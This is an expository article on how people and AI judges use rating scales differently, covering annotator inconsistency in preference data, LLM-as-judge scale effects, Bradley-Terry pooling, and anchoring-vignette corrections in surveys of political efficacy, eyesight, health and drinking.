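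Some of the difference between people's scores must come from how they use the scale. Eight participants gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" average scores ranging from 21 to 100, and it is hard to see what they could have disagreed about. Real disagreement is more plausible when three participants scored a model's answer of "yes" to whether God exists at 71, 17 and 17.

A participant's own ratings can conflict as well. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 percent of them. One participant rated an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. They also examined PluriHarms, where annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the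 same meaning but different wording, 29 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise around a common average. But scale use might explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point inconsistency, so strict raters would tend to look reliable. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could then favor strict raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

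Consistency checks also miss annotators who apply different criteria. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be perfectly consistent. Eva, in the example, would pass any consistency check.

Finally, a person may have no definite threshold. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater finds more than one rating reasonable. Suppose 20 percent of raters consider a comment toxic, 50 percent consider it not toxic, and 30 percent could accept either answer. If the undecided split evenly when they have to choose, 35 percent answer "toxic", the same result as if everyone had a definite view and 35 percent found the comment toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers cannot distinguish such cases unless the options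 include one for the undecided. In one toxicity task, the AI judge that agreed best with people's full sets of acceptable answers ranked seventh of eight when the researchers used forced answers.

### Language models as raters

Many developers now use language models as judges, and the choice of scale affects their scores too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in their range. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when one rater's scores are consistently higher or more spread out than another's.

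Agreement between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The ranking was different on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, where 0–10 gave the highest agreement. With 25 items from each benchmark, differences of this size may not be very stable.

The models also rated the same items differently on different scales. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, a model's ratings of the same MT-Bench answers on the three scales had an average agreement of 0.74, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, had only 0.48. On STS-B, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the average was about 0.94. The six judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind current models, so newer judges may be more consistent.

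The results for SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, look most like a difference in scale use. The models' scores correlated fairly well with the human scores, but the intraclass correlation on the 0–5 scale was only 0.58. This happens when two groups rank items similarly but their scores differ in average or spread, as Ana's do from Ben's and Clara's.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe a model that represents such differences explicitly. People and the AI judge each have their own thresholds, and the quality that the judge perceives is a transformed version of the quality that people perceive:

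Z_judge = b · Z_human + g · X.

Here b stretches or compresses the human scale, X contains features such as the length of the response, and g measures how much these features influence the judge relative to people. To fit the model, a researcher first obtains the probability that the judge gives each rating, either from the judge's output probabilities or by asking it many times. These probabilities determine the judge's thresholds and its Z for each response, apart from an additive constant. The researcher fixes this constant by setting the lowest threshold to zero, then estimates b, g and the human thresholds with a regression on human ratings of the same responses.

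Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on six judges and two benchmarks, and the corrected ratings matched human ratings better. The predictions improved even without the features in X. The method gives all the human annotators a single set of thresholds, so it can translate a judge's scale into the average person's but can't distinguish Ana's use of the scale from Ben's. It also requires human and AI ratings of the same responses.

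### Standardizing each rater's scores

A simpler correction is to put each rater's scores on a common footing, and organizers of machine translation evaluations have long done this. *MCIQA-2K* (2026), a dataset of quality ratings for colorized images, uses the standard formula. If r_ij is rater i's rating of item j, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of all that rater's ratings, the standardized rating, or z-score, is

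z_ij = (r_ij − μ_i) / σ_i.

Subtracting each annotator's mean removes a shift in thresholds, and dividing by the annotator's standard deviation removes stretching or compression. The researchers then average the z-scores for each item. In the earlier example, Ana's 2, 3, 4, Ben's 1, 2, 3 and Clara's 1, 3, 5 all become −1, 0, 1.

The method works there because all three raters saw the same responses. Suppose instead that two raters use a 100-point scale in exactly the same way, but one receives good translations and rates them 70, 80 and 90, while the other receives poor ones and rates them 20, 30 and 40. Both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 10, so both become z-scores of −1, 0 and 1. The best poor translation, rated 40, now scores higher than the worst good one, rated 70, so the correction has reversed an order that the raw ratings had right. A third rater who gave 49, 50 and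 51 to three nearly identical translations would also end up with −1, 0 and 1.

Assigning items at random reduces this problem, provided each rater sees enough of them. If the quality of items has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average quality of 25 random items has a standard error of 4 points. With 4 items it is 10 points, which could easily exceed the difference in strictness that the method is supposed to remove. If each rater sees the responses to only one prompt, every prompt's z-scores average zero, so the ratings provide no more information about the prompt offset than pairwise labels would.

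Standardizing sets each rater's average to zero, so it removes any real difference in average opinion, even when raters see the same items. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), the average rating was 2.69 for Japanese participants and about 1.98 for Argentine and Italian ones. The researchers attributed most of this difference to scale use because it largely disappeared after standardization, but it would have done so whatever its cause. Better evidence that the groups used the scale differently is the share of ratings at either end of it, which was 26 percent in Japan and nearly half in the other two countries.

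Kirk and colleagues raise the same problem for PRISM. Someone who scores every response low may be a harsh rater, or may belong to a community that all 21 models serve badly. PRISM's data cannot separate the two explanations, and standardizing the scores would erase the evidence for the second. The paper's ranking of the models was the same with raw and standardized scores, as one would expect when each model's score averages over many people. Differences in scale use do not average out this way for a single response with one or two ratings.

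PRISM also compared groups by counting which model's response each participant scored higher, treating small gaps as ties. By this measure, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Stricter thresholds in one region cannot cause these differences, because they shift both scores in a comparison equally. The differences could still come from what people asked about, or from chance, since rankings based on 100 participants were very noisy.

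### Pooling choices from different annotators

Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators and fit one set of scores. Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices need not follow it. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount as B is better than C. A careful annotator prefers A to B, and B to C, 90 percent of the time, and a hurried one does so 60 percent of the time. If each supplies half the labels, the pooled figure for both pairs is 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, doubling the gap squares the odds, so A should be chosen over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. But the careful annotator would choose A over C 98.8 percent of the time and the hurried one 69.2 percent, which averages to 84 percent, so no single set of scores can fit all three pooled figures.

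The order of the responses is still right in this case, but it can be wrong when discrimination varies between pairs. That is likely, because some differences are obvious and others take careful checking. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which A is best and C is worst. With one choice of numbers, annotators prefer A to B 52.5 percent of the time, A to C 52.5 percent, and B to C 62.2 percent. The majority is right on every pair, but the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above A because its clear win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

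A cycle test can detect this. The log odds of a choice are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and in a Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between two scores. Around any loop of comparisons these differences must cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

In Xing's example they add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no set of scores fits. Xing applied the idea to 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. No set of scores could account for 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it may not come from limited attention, because, as Xing points out, pooling different people and prompts can also create cycles.

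A developer cannot run this test on a dataset with only two responses to each prompt, because two responses cannot form a loop of comparisons. For a single pair, a difference in scores can explain any choice frequency, so the Bradley-Terry model always fits.

An even split is especially hard to interpret because either a small quality gap or low discrimination can produce it. The two responses may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that annotators seldom notice. Xing shows that a habit, such as favoring the answer on the left, can also hide a difference in quality. Labels also carry much less information when annotators pay little attention. Halving an annotator's discrimination roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two close responses is better.

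An even split may mean that half the annotators firmly prefer each response, or that nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models three underlying reactions, which are preferring the first response, preferring the second, and preferring neither. When annotators must choose, those who prefer neither still pick one, so anonymous binary labels don't show how common that reaction was. Letting annotators abstain allows researchers to estimate its share, although, according to the paper, an abstention doesn't always mean that the responses are incomparable.

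Real disagreement creates a further problem, because the pooled scores have to favor some annotators over others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. The paper proves that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

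Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20 percent it is worth 10. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximize average benefit. But 80 percent of the labels will favor the response that leaves it out. If the information were worth only 1 to low-income students, the average would be −0.6 and the labels would be the same. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such labels, however many there are. Pooling the labels does give the right order if the variation between annotators is similar for every response. Ratings could in principle distinguish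 a benefit of 1 from a benefit of 10, but only if both groups of students used the scale the same way.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness pairs scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of the prompts. A model trained on both kinds of pairs, with nothing to mark which was which, did so for 25.1 percent. One of their remedies is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response, so that developers can see where judgments conflict.

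If a developer records who made each label and annotators judge overlapping sets of pairs, the developer can estimate each annotator's discrimination and find groups with different tastes. The developer would still not know the annotators' thresholds, because finding those requires ratings of cases that all annotators can be assumed to see the same way.

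## How anchoring vignettes correct survey answers

When two people rate the same anchoring vignette differently, the researcher attributes the difference to their thresholds and adjusts their other ratings to correct for it. King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004, and the World Health Organization soon used it in surveys across dozens of countries.

### A self-assessment and several vignettes

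King and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about political efficacy, the influence people have over their government. Respondents rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, choosing one of five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then answer almost the same question, with the same five options, about fictional people, usually five to seven of them.

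All the people in the vignettes lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbors back an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks set to win. Moses would like things to change, but he can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and keeps quiet. The other three fall in between, including Jane, who sees no point in voting for the party that promises to help because the government is certain to win.

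The vignettes also determine what the corrected answers measure. "Say in government" could mean many things, but these five stories mostly concern influence through elections, so the corrected answers measure that kind of influence. A researcher studying another kind would need different vignettes.

### The two assumptions

**Response consistency** is the assumption that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for the thing being measured, here their own situation. Thresholds may differ between respondents, but each respondent has to apply the same thresholds throughout. The assumption fails if people who feel inferior to Alison and Moses use a higher threshold for "a lot of say" when rating themselves than when rating the vignettes.

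**Vignette equivalence** is the assumption that everyone perceives a vignette as showing the same level, apart from random error. It fails if some respondents think of elections when they read about Alison and others think of personal connections. King and colleagues found another failure while drafting health questions about people who could run 20 kilometers. With some wordings, people in sub-Saharan Africa told interviewers that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and they judged such a person less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometers.

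Respondents may rate the same vignette differently. The method depends on strict respondents rating the vignettes strictly, because those ratings show the researcher how strict they are. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, names educational testing as the one field where the method clearly does not work. A vignette for a mathematics test would have to be a question on which all students had identical knowledge, and no such question exists.

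The correction can still help when response consistency holds only roughly. Let d be the amount by which a person's thresholds shift their self-rating, and d′ the amount by which they shift the vignette ratings. Subtracting d′ from d leaves an error of d − d′. King (2007), in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*, argues that this error will usually be smaller than d, since the same person produces both shifts, and that vignettes will almost never make the bias worse. The correction reduces the error only when d′ lies between 0 and 2d. If someone rates themselves 0.5 points too high and the vignettes 0.3 points too low, the correction increases the error from 0.5 to 0.8. How often this happens has to be measured, and later researchers have tested both assumptions directly.

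### Recoding answers relative to the vignettes

The simplest correction needs no statistical model. It replaces each person's self-rating with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. Let y be the self-rating and z_1, z_2, …, z_J the person's ratings of J vignettes, from the lowest level to the highest. The recoded answer C is

- 1 if y < z_1
- 2 if y = z_1
- 3 if z_1 < y < z_2
- 4 if y = z_2

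and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y > z_J. There are 2J + 1 codes because a self-rating can match any of the J vignettes or fall into one of the J + 1 gaps around them.

Suppose Lena and Omar answer the question on a ten-point scale, with three vignettes.

| Respondent | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self | Recoded answer (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lena | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Omar | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

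Lena rates her own influence at 6 and Omar rates his at 4, so Lena appears to have more. But Lena rates herself below Jane, while Omar rates himself above Jane. If Lena and Omar both understand Jane to have the same level of influence, Omar must have more than Lena, and the recoded answers reverse the original order. King and colleagues illustrate the method with a similar pair of respondents, whose codes are also 3 and 5.

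The recode turns ratings into comparisons. It uses each person's ratings only to determine whether they place themselves above or below a vignette, and it never compares Lena's numbers with Omar's. Lena's thresholds affect her ratings of herself and of Jane alike, so they cancel out, just as an annotator's thresholds do when the annotator compares two responses. Unlike ordinary pairwise labels, the recoded ratings compare both Lena and Omar with Jane, which connects two people who would otherwise have no comparison in common.

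Recoded answers can still reflect differences in scale use when the categories are wide, although King and colleagues describe them as free of such differences. For example, two respondents who both have a level of 5.5 can get different codes when the vignette is at 4.5. If the first has Ana's thresholds from the earlier example (2, 4, 6 and 8), the respondent and the vignette both fall into category 3, so they match and the respondent gets code 2. If the second has Ben's (3, 5, 7 and 9), the vignette falls into category 2 and the respondent into category 3, which gives a higher code. A match therefore means only that two levels are in the same category. This problem doesn't affect the reversal between Lena and Omar, because they are on opposite sides of Jane.

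### Ties and misordered vignettes

Respondents often give two vignettes the same rating, or rate them in the reverse of the order the researcher intended. More than one condition in the recode may then be true. In *anchors*, a guide to software for analyzing vignettes, Wand, King and Lau record the range from the lowest code that fits to the highest. The table shows the results for two vignettes, where z_1 should be below z_2.

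| Ratings | Possible codes (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Vignettes in the right order | One code |
| Vignettes tied or reversed, self-rating below both | 1 |
| Vignettes tied or reversed, self-rating above both | 5 |
| Vignettes tied, self-rating equal to both | 2 to 4 |
| Vignettes reversed, self-rating equal to the lower rating | 1 to 4 |
| Vignettes reversed, self-rating equal to the higher rating | 2 to 5 |
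| Vignettes reversed, self-rating between them | 1 to 5 |

Someone who rates Alison 4, themselves 5 and Moses 6 is in the last row. They rate themselves below Moses, which gives code 1, and above Alison, which gives code 5. Every code is possible, so we can't learn anything about that person's level from these answers. But rating the vignettes in the wrong order doesn't affect the code if the self-rating is clearly above or below both of them.

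These problems can affect a large share of respondents. Wand and colleagues analyze a survey in which 3,500 people rated their own freedom to criticize the government and that of six people in vignettes. The most common pattern, from 233 respondents, was to give all six the same rating. The other 3,267 used at least two categories, but only 773 of them never contradicted the intended order.

The intended order was partly at fault. The researchers had ranked Kay, who often criticizes the government in newspapers and sees little risk in it, as the freest. Next came Michael, who speaks his mind to anyone although he knows that criticism is frowned upon. But 32 percent of respondents rated Michael as freer than Kay, and only 24 percent rated Kay as freer. Swapping these two vignettes, and two others with the same problem, raised the number of fully consistent respondents from 773 to 1,246. Wand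 and colleagues observe that reasonable people might disagree about the order. If respondents do disagree, no single order will suit all of them, and vignette equivalence fails for that pair.

Researchers comparing groups still have to decide how to handle the ambiguous answers. Dropping them is safe only if the people who gave them are otherwise like everyone else. King and colleagues divided each ambiguous answer equally among its possible codes. Later software can instead predict the likely code from characteristics such as age and education, or assume the least informative outcome as a worst case. When Wand and colleagues used all six vignettes in the freedom survey, the choice of method changed the results considerably. With three well-chosen vignettes, fewer answers were ambiguous and the choice made little difference.

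### Measuring distances with two vignettes

The recode shows that Omar has more say than Lena, but not how much more. Measuring the distance takes a stronger assumption about how people use the scale. Suppose that people perceive every level without error, can give any number as a rating, and stretch or shift the scale only in a straight line. If a respondent's level is μ and the vignettes are at θ_1 and θ_2, the three ratings are

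y = a + bμ

z_1 = a + bθ_1

z_2 = a + bθ_2.

The shift a and the stretch b (a positive number) can differ from person to person, but response consistency makes them the same in all three lines. Vignette equivalence makes θ_1 and θ_2 the same for every respondent. Subtracting the second line from the others removes a:

y − z_1 = b(μ − θ_1)

z_2 − z_1 = b(θ_2 − θ_1).

Dividing one by the other removes b. If the researcher sets θ_1 to 0 and θ_2 to 1, what remains is

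μ = (y − z_1) / (z_2 − z_1).

With Moses at 0 and Alison at 1, Lena's level is (6 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.33 and Omar's is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The formula corrects for both Omar's lower ratings and his narrower use of the scale.

The values 0 and 1 are a convention. Putting Moses at 10 and Alison at 20 would put Lena at 13.3 and Omar at 17.5, with the same order and relative distances. The Celsius scale similarly assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. A level of 0 means having as much say as Moses rather than no say at all, so a respondent with less say than Moses gets a negative number. Vignettes thus make people's answers comparable without supplying a natural zero. Someone would still have to decide which vignette shows *enough* say.

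The formula is also sensitive to small errors when the two vignette ratings are close together. If Omar had rated Alison 4 instead of 5, his level would have been 1, not 0.75. If he had given Moses and Alison the same rating, the formula would have divided by zero.

King and colleagues adapted the idea from a 1977 paper by the political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey, who studied surveys in which voters placed themselves and the presidential candidates on scales of political opinion. Aldrich and McKelvey assumed that each candidate's actual position was the same for all voters and that each voter shifted and stretched the scale in their own way, so the candidates could serve as anchors. But candidates may try to appear different to different voters, which would make them poor anchors, whereas researchers write vignettes themselves and can revise them. Researchers have since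 used vignettes to study political opinion too. In *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, Lin and Lee (2023) use them to examine whether where people place themselves between left and right is comparable across countries.

### A model of levels and thresholds

Respondents choose from a few categories and make errors, and asking everyone to rate every vignette is expensive. For these reasons, King and colleagues also developed a three-part statistical model, the compound hierarchical ordered probit (CHOPIT).

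**The respondent's level.** Respondent i has an actual level μ_i, which depends on characteristics X_i such as country, age and education:

μ_i = X_i β + η_i.

The numbers in β give the effect of each characteristic, and η_i is respondent i's individual deviation. Researchers can estimate the size of these deviations only if the survey asks several questions about the same thing. The respondent perceives this level with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the unit of the scale.

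Vignette j has an actual level θ_j, which respondents perceive with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The level has no subscript i because the model assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that the level is the same for every respondent.

**The thresholds.** Each respondent's thresholds depend on characteristics V_i, which may be the same ones as in X_i:

τ_(i,1) = γ_1 V_i

τ_(i,k) = τ_(i,k−1) + exp(γ_k V_i).

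The exponential is always positive, so each threshold is higher than the one before. The model encodes response consistency by using the same γ for self-ratings and vignette ratings.

Self-ratings alone cannot separate levels from thresholds. The probability that a respondent answers in category k or lower is

Φ(τ_(i,k) − μ_i),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the same constant to a group's levels and thresholds changes nothing, much as a prompt offset cancels in a comparison. For a vignette the probability is

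Φ((τ_(i,k) − θ_j) / σ).

Raising the thresholds changes this probability, because θ_j stays where it is.

Suppose everyone in one country has a level of 0 and a first threshold of 0.5, so that 69 percent of people answer "no say at all". In another country, the level is 1 and the first threshold is 1.5, so 69 percent also give that answer, although people there have more say. Both countries then rate a vignette at level 1, with σ = 1. In the first country, 31 percent of people put it in the bottom category, compared with 69 percent in the second. The researcher can conclude that the second country has higher thresholds and therefore higher levels.

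King and colleagues simulated 1,000 surveys in which one country's level and thresholds were both one unit higher than another's. An ordinary model without vignettes showed no difference between the countries' levels, while CHOPIT recovered the one-unit difference. Because the simulated answers were generated from CHOPIT itself, the result shows that the estimation works when the model's assumptions are true, but not that real respondents satisfy them.

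CHOPIT saves money because the vignettes can go to a random subset of respondents. The researcher learns from this subset how thresholds vary with age or country, then applies the result to everyone else. The price is that two people with the same characteristics must have the same thresholds. That could be a serious limitation, since demographics mostly failed to predict how people spaced the answer categories in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*

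Researchers can check for this among respondents who rated both themselves and the vignettes. Among people with the same characteristics, self-ratings and vignette ratings should be unrelated. If people who rate themselves low also tend to rate the vignettes low, some are stricter than others for reasons that the model leaves out. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises researchers who lack good predictors of thresholds to ask every respondent both kinds of question.

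### Political influence in China and Mexico

In June 2002, King and colleagues gave the clean-water vignettes to 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently voted out the party that had governed for 71 years, in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, while China had had nothing comparable. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did.

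A model without vignettes, which controlled for age, sex and education, put China 0.670 units above Mexico (standard error 0.082). CHOPIT put China 0.364 units below Mexico (standard error 0.090). The estimated thresholds explain the change. The threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.06 units lower in China, so Chinese respondents chose higher answers even though they had less influence.

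The simple recode also reversed the order. It doesn't use a statistical model, so the reversal is harder to blame on the details of the model. The recode also showed that 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, who can't vote and suffers in silence.

The model also put the five vignettes in the intended order, from Moses at 0.62 to Alison at 1.28, although nothing in it required this. That supports the idea that respondents saw the vignettes as steps on one scale, though some steps were small: the top two were only 0.09 units apart.

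There is no objective measure of political efficacy to compare these results with. King and colleagues rely on political facts, which make it very likely that Mexicans had more say but do not indicate how much more. The study is therefore good evidence that the correction moved the answers in the right direction, but not that 0.364 is the right size or that the method would work for two countries with similar politics.

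### Eyesight in China and Slovakia

A study of eyesight allowed a better test, because an eye chart can measure vision without a rating scale. The World Health Organization surveyed 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Respondents said how much difficulty they had in recognizing a person they knew from across the road, from "none" to "extreme". A random half answered the same question about people in eight vignettes. One was Angela, who needs glasses to read newsprint but easily recognizes faces from 10 meters away. A random half also took the eye test, in which people say which way each E on a chart faces.

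All the figures in the table rise as vision gets worse. The eye-chart result is the distance, in meters, at which a person with normal vision would see as well as the respondent does at 6 meters. The other two rows use the scale of the statistical models.

| Measure | Slovakia | China | Slovakia minus China (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye chart | 8.0 | 10.8 | −2.77 (0.45) |
| Self-ratings without vignettes | 0.660 | 0.673 | −0.013 (0.053) |
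| Self-ratings corrected with CHOPIT | 0.286 | 0.749 | −0.463 (0.053) |

The Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision than the Slovaks on an eye chart test, which King and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of glasses. The two groups' self-ratings were almost the same before correction, because the Slovaks had higher standards for their own eyesight and reported difficulties more readily. After correction with the vignettes, the self-ratings also showed worse vision among the Chinese respondents.

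This is stronger evidence than the political study provides, because eye chart results don't depend on how people use words like "mild" and "severe". But it still compares only two national averages, and the eye chart and the model use different units. The results confirm which country had worse eyesight, but they don't show whether the correction was the right size or whether it improved the estimates for individual respondents.

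### How many vignettes, and where to put them

One vignette is enough to estimate CHOPIT, and King and colleagues found that the first two or three bring most of the benefit if they are close to the respondents' own levels. They still typically used five to seven at that early stage. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, work with the World Health Organization sometimes used as many as 12 because the respondents came from much of the world. More similar respondents should need fewer. Giving each quarter of the respondents a different one of four vignettes adds only one question per person.

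Where vignettes fall on the scale matters more than how many there are. A vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day is useless for measuring mobility, since everyone will place themselves below that person. The most useful vignettes divide respondents into groups of similar size. A researcher who cares most about one part of the scale, such as the line between poor and very poor health, should put more vignettes there.

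King and Wand (2006), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed a way to choose among vignettes after a trial survey. It measures how evenly a set of vignettes spreads people across the codes, using entropy:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_(2J+1) ln p_(2J+1)),

where p_c is the share of respondents with code c. If everyone has the same code, H is zero and the vignettes have distinguished nobody. If all the codes are equally common, H reaches its maximum of ln(2J + 1), which is 1.10 for one vignette and 1.61 for two. Where ties and misordering leave several codes possible, researchers can calculate the lowest value of H that fits the answers. This minimum counts only the information that the vignettes certainly provide.

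Wand and colleagues apply this to the freedom survey. A set of four vignettes had a minimum entropy of 1.90 and left 1,013 of the 3,500 respondents with an ambiguous code. Without the vignette about Michael, the minimum entropy was 1.85, and only 532 respondents had an ambiguous code. Dropping that vignette therefore lost little information and nearly halved the number of respondents with ambiguous codes.

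A poor pair of vignettes can be less informative than a single good one. The vignettes about Kay and Michael, to whom 44 percent of respondents gave the same rating, together had a minimum entropy of 0.92. The vignette about Bob, who sometimes writes to newspapers about politics but hides his real name, had a minimum entropy of 1.04 by itself. King reports that for questions about sleep in China, too, one vignette could be more informative than three. Researchers therefore do best to test many vignettes on a small sample and keep the few that separate people well.

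The order of the questions can affect the answers too. King and colleagues recommend asking for the self-rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* warns that vignettes shown beforehand would influence the self-rating, and that the influence would depend on which vignette came first. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, which reports experiments in a telephone survey and an online survey, views this influence more favorably, as a way to communicate what the question means.

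Asking people directly whether they have more say than Moses involves no thresholds, but such comparisons have had problems in surveys. King and colleagues got worse results when they asked respondents which vignette was closest to their own situation, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind. Asking about one vignette at a time worked better, according to *Anchoring Vignettes*, but did not fully correct for differences between respondents. In the experiments in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, merging the vignette and the self-rating into one comparison made answers inconsistent and less informative. People comparing themselves with Moses have to judge their own lives against a few sentences about a stranger, whereas an annotator comparing two AI responses has both texts on the screen.

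## How well the vignette assumptions have held

King and colleagues' eyesight study compared only national averages, so it could not show whether individual respondents judged themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. Later researchers tested the two assumptions more directly. The results have been mostly unfavorable in health surveys, but in other settings the correction has sometimes improved the answers even when the assumptions failed strict tests.

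### Comparing two estimates of the same thresholds

In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested response consistency on people aged 50 and over in England. Respondents rated their own difficulty with cognition (memory and concentration) and mobility, then rated three vignettes for each. They had also taken nine cognitive tests, such as recalling ten words or naming as many animals as possible in a minute. For mobility, people aged 60 and over did a timed eight-foot walk and said whether they had trouble with particular tasks, such as climbing stairs or picking up a coin.

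These measures provide a second way to estimate thresholds. Suppose two groups have the same test scores, but one reports more difficulty. If the tests capture everything relevant about cognition, the difference must come from the thresholds people apply to themselves. Vignette ratings are used to estimate the thresholds people apply to others, and response consistency requires the two sets of thresholds to be equal. Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected equality for both cognition (1,782 people, p = 0.003) and mobility (1,280 people, p < 0.001).

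For example, people under 65 who were not working reported more trouble with memory than working people with the same test scores, but they were no stricter about the vignettes. They may have exaggerated their own difficulties to justify being out of work. They had no such reason to exaggerate a stranger's, so vignettes cannot correct for this. The tests may also have missed some ability that working people have more of, in which case the assumption could still hold.

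To allow for gaps in the tests, the researchers added a weaker check that compares only the distances between thresholds. If the tests miss part of the decline that comes with age, older people's thresholds will all appear too high by the same amount b. The estimates are then τ_1 + b and τ_2 + b, but the distance between them is still τ_2 − τ_1. Response consistency failed this check for mobility (p = 0.026) but not for cognition (p = 0.287). Passing doesn't prove that response consistency holds, since two sets of thresholds can have the same spacing at different heights.

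The correction also failed to bring the self-ratings closer to the objective measures. Bago d'Uva and colleagues predicted each respondent's level from characteristics such as age and wealth, with and without the vignettes, and compared both predictions with the level that the objective measures implied. With the vignettes, the correlation fell from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. They cite a study by Vonková and Hullegie that found a similarly disappointing result for cognition, but not for mobility, in a European survey.

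White respondents rated the vignettes more severely than respondents from ethnic minorities did, so the correction made the minority respondents' own health look much worse. The objective measures did not support this. The small number of minority respondents may have contributed to the mismatch, since about 99 percent of the sample was white, leaving roughly 20 minority respondents for cognition and 15 for mobility.

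### A better result for drinking

For *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (2007), Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues collected completed questionnaires from about 3,500 students at University College Dublin. Students described their own drinking on a five-step scale from "mild" to "extreme" and rated four fictional students who had a stated number of drinks on a night out. They also reported how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day, which served as the benchmark.

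The table shows the share of ratings that were "excessive" or "extreme". The first two percentage columns come from students who drank that row's amount themselves.

| Drinks | Own drinking | Vignette with about the same amount | Same vignette, rated by all students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–6 | 6.9% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–9 (7–10 in the vignette) | 19.6% | 19.2% | 38.7% |
| 10 or more | 47.8% | 39.9% | 70.3% |

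Heavy drinkers rated the drinking in the vignettes leniently and their own almost as leniently, as response consistency predicts. The two ratings matched less closely among students who had five or six drinks. Of these students, 18.7 percent called their own drinking mild, but only 7.8 percent called it mild when a fictional student drank that much.

The correction moved the self-ratings toward the benchmark. Foreign students drank less than Irish students, but they also had stricter standards, which hid much of the difference. Their self-ratings were 0.22 units lower than Irish students' before the correction and 0.57 units lower after it, compared with a gap of 0.84 in the model of reported drinks. Across all students, the correlation between the levels underlying the self-ratings and the reported drinks rose from about 0.64 to 0.74. *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes for the Correction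 of Response Scale* (2011), the published version of the study, also concludes that the correction is quite effective.

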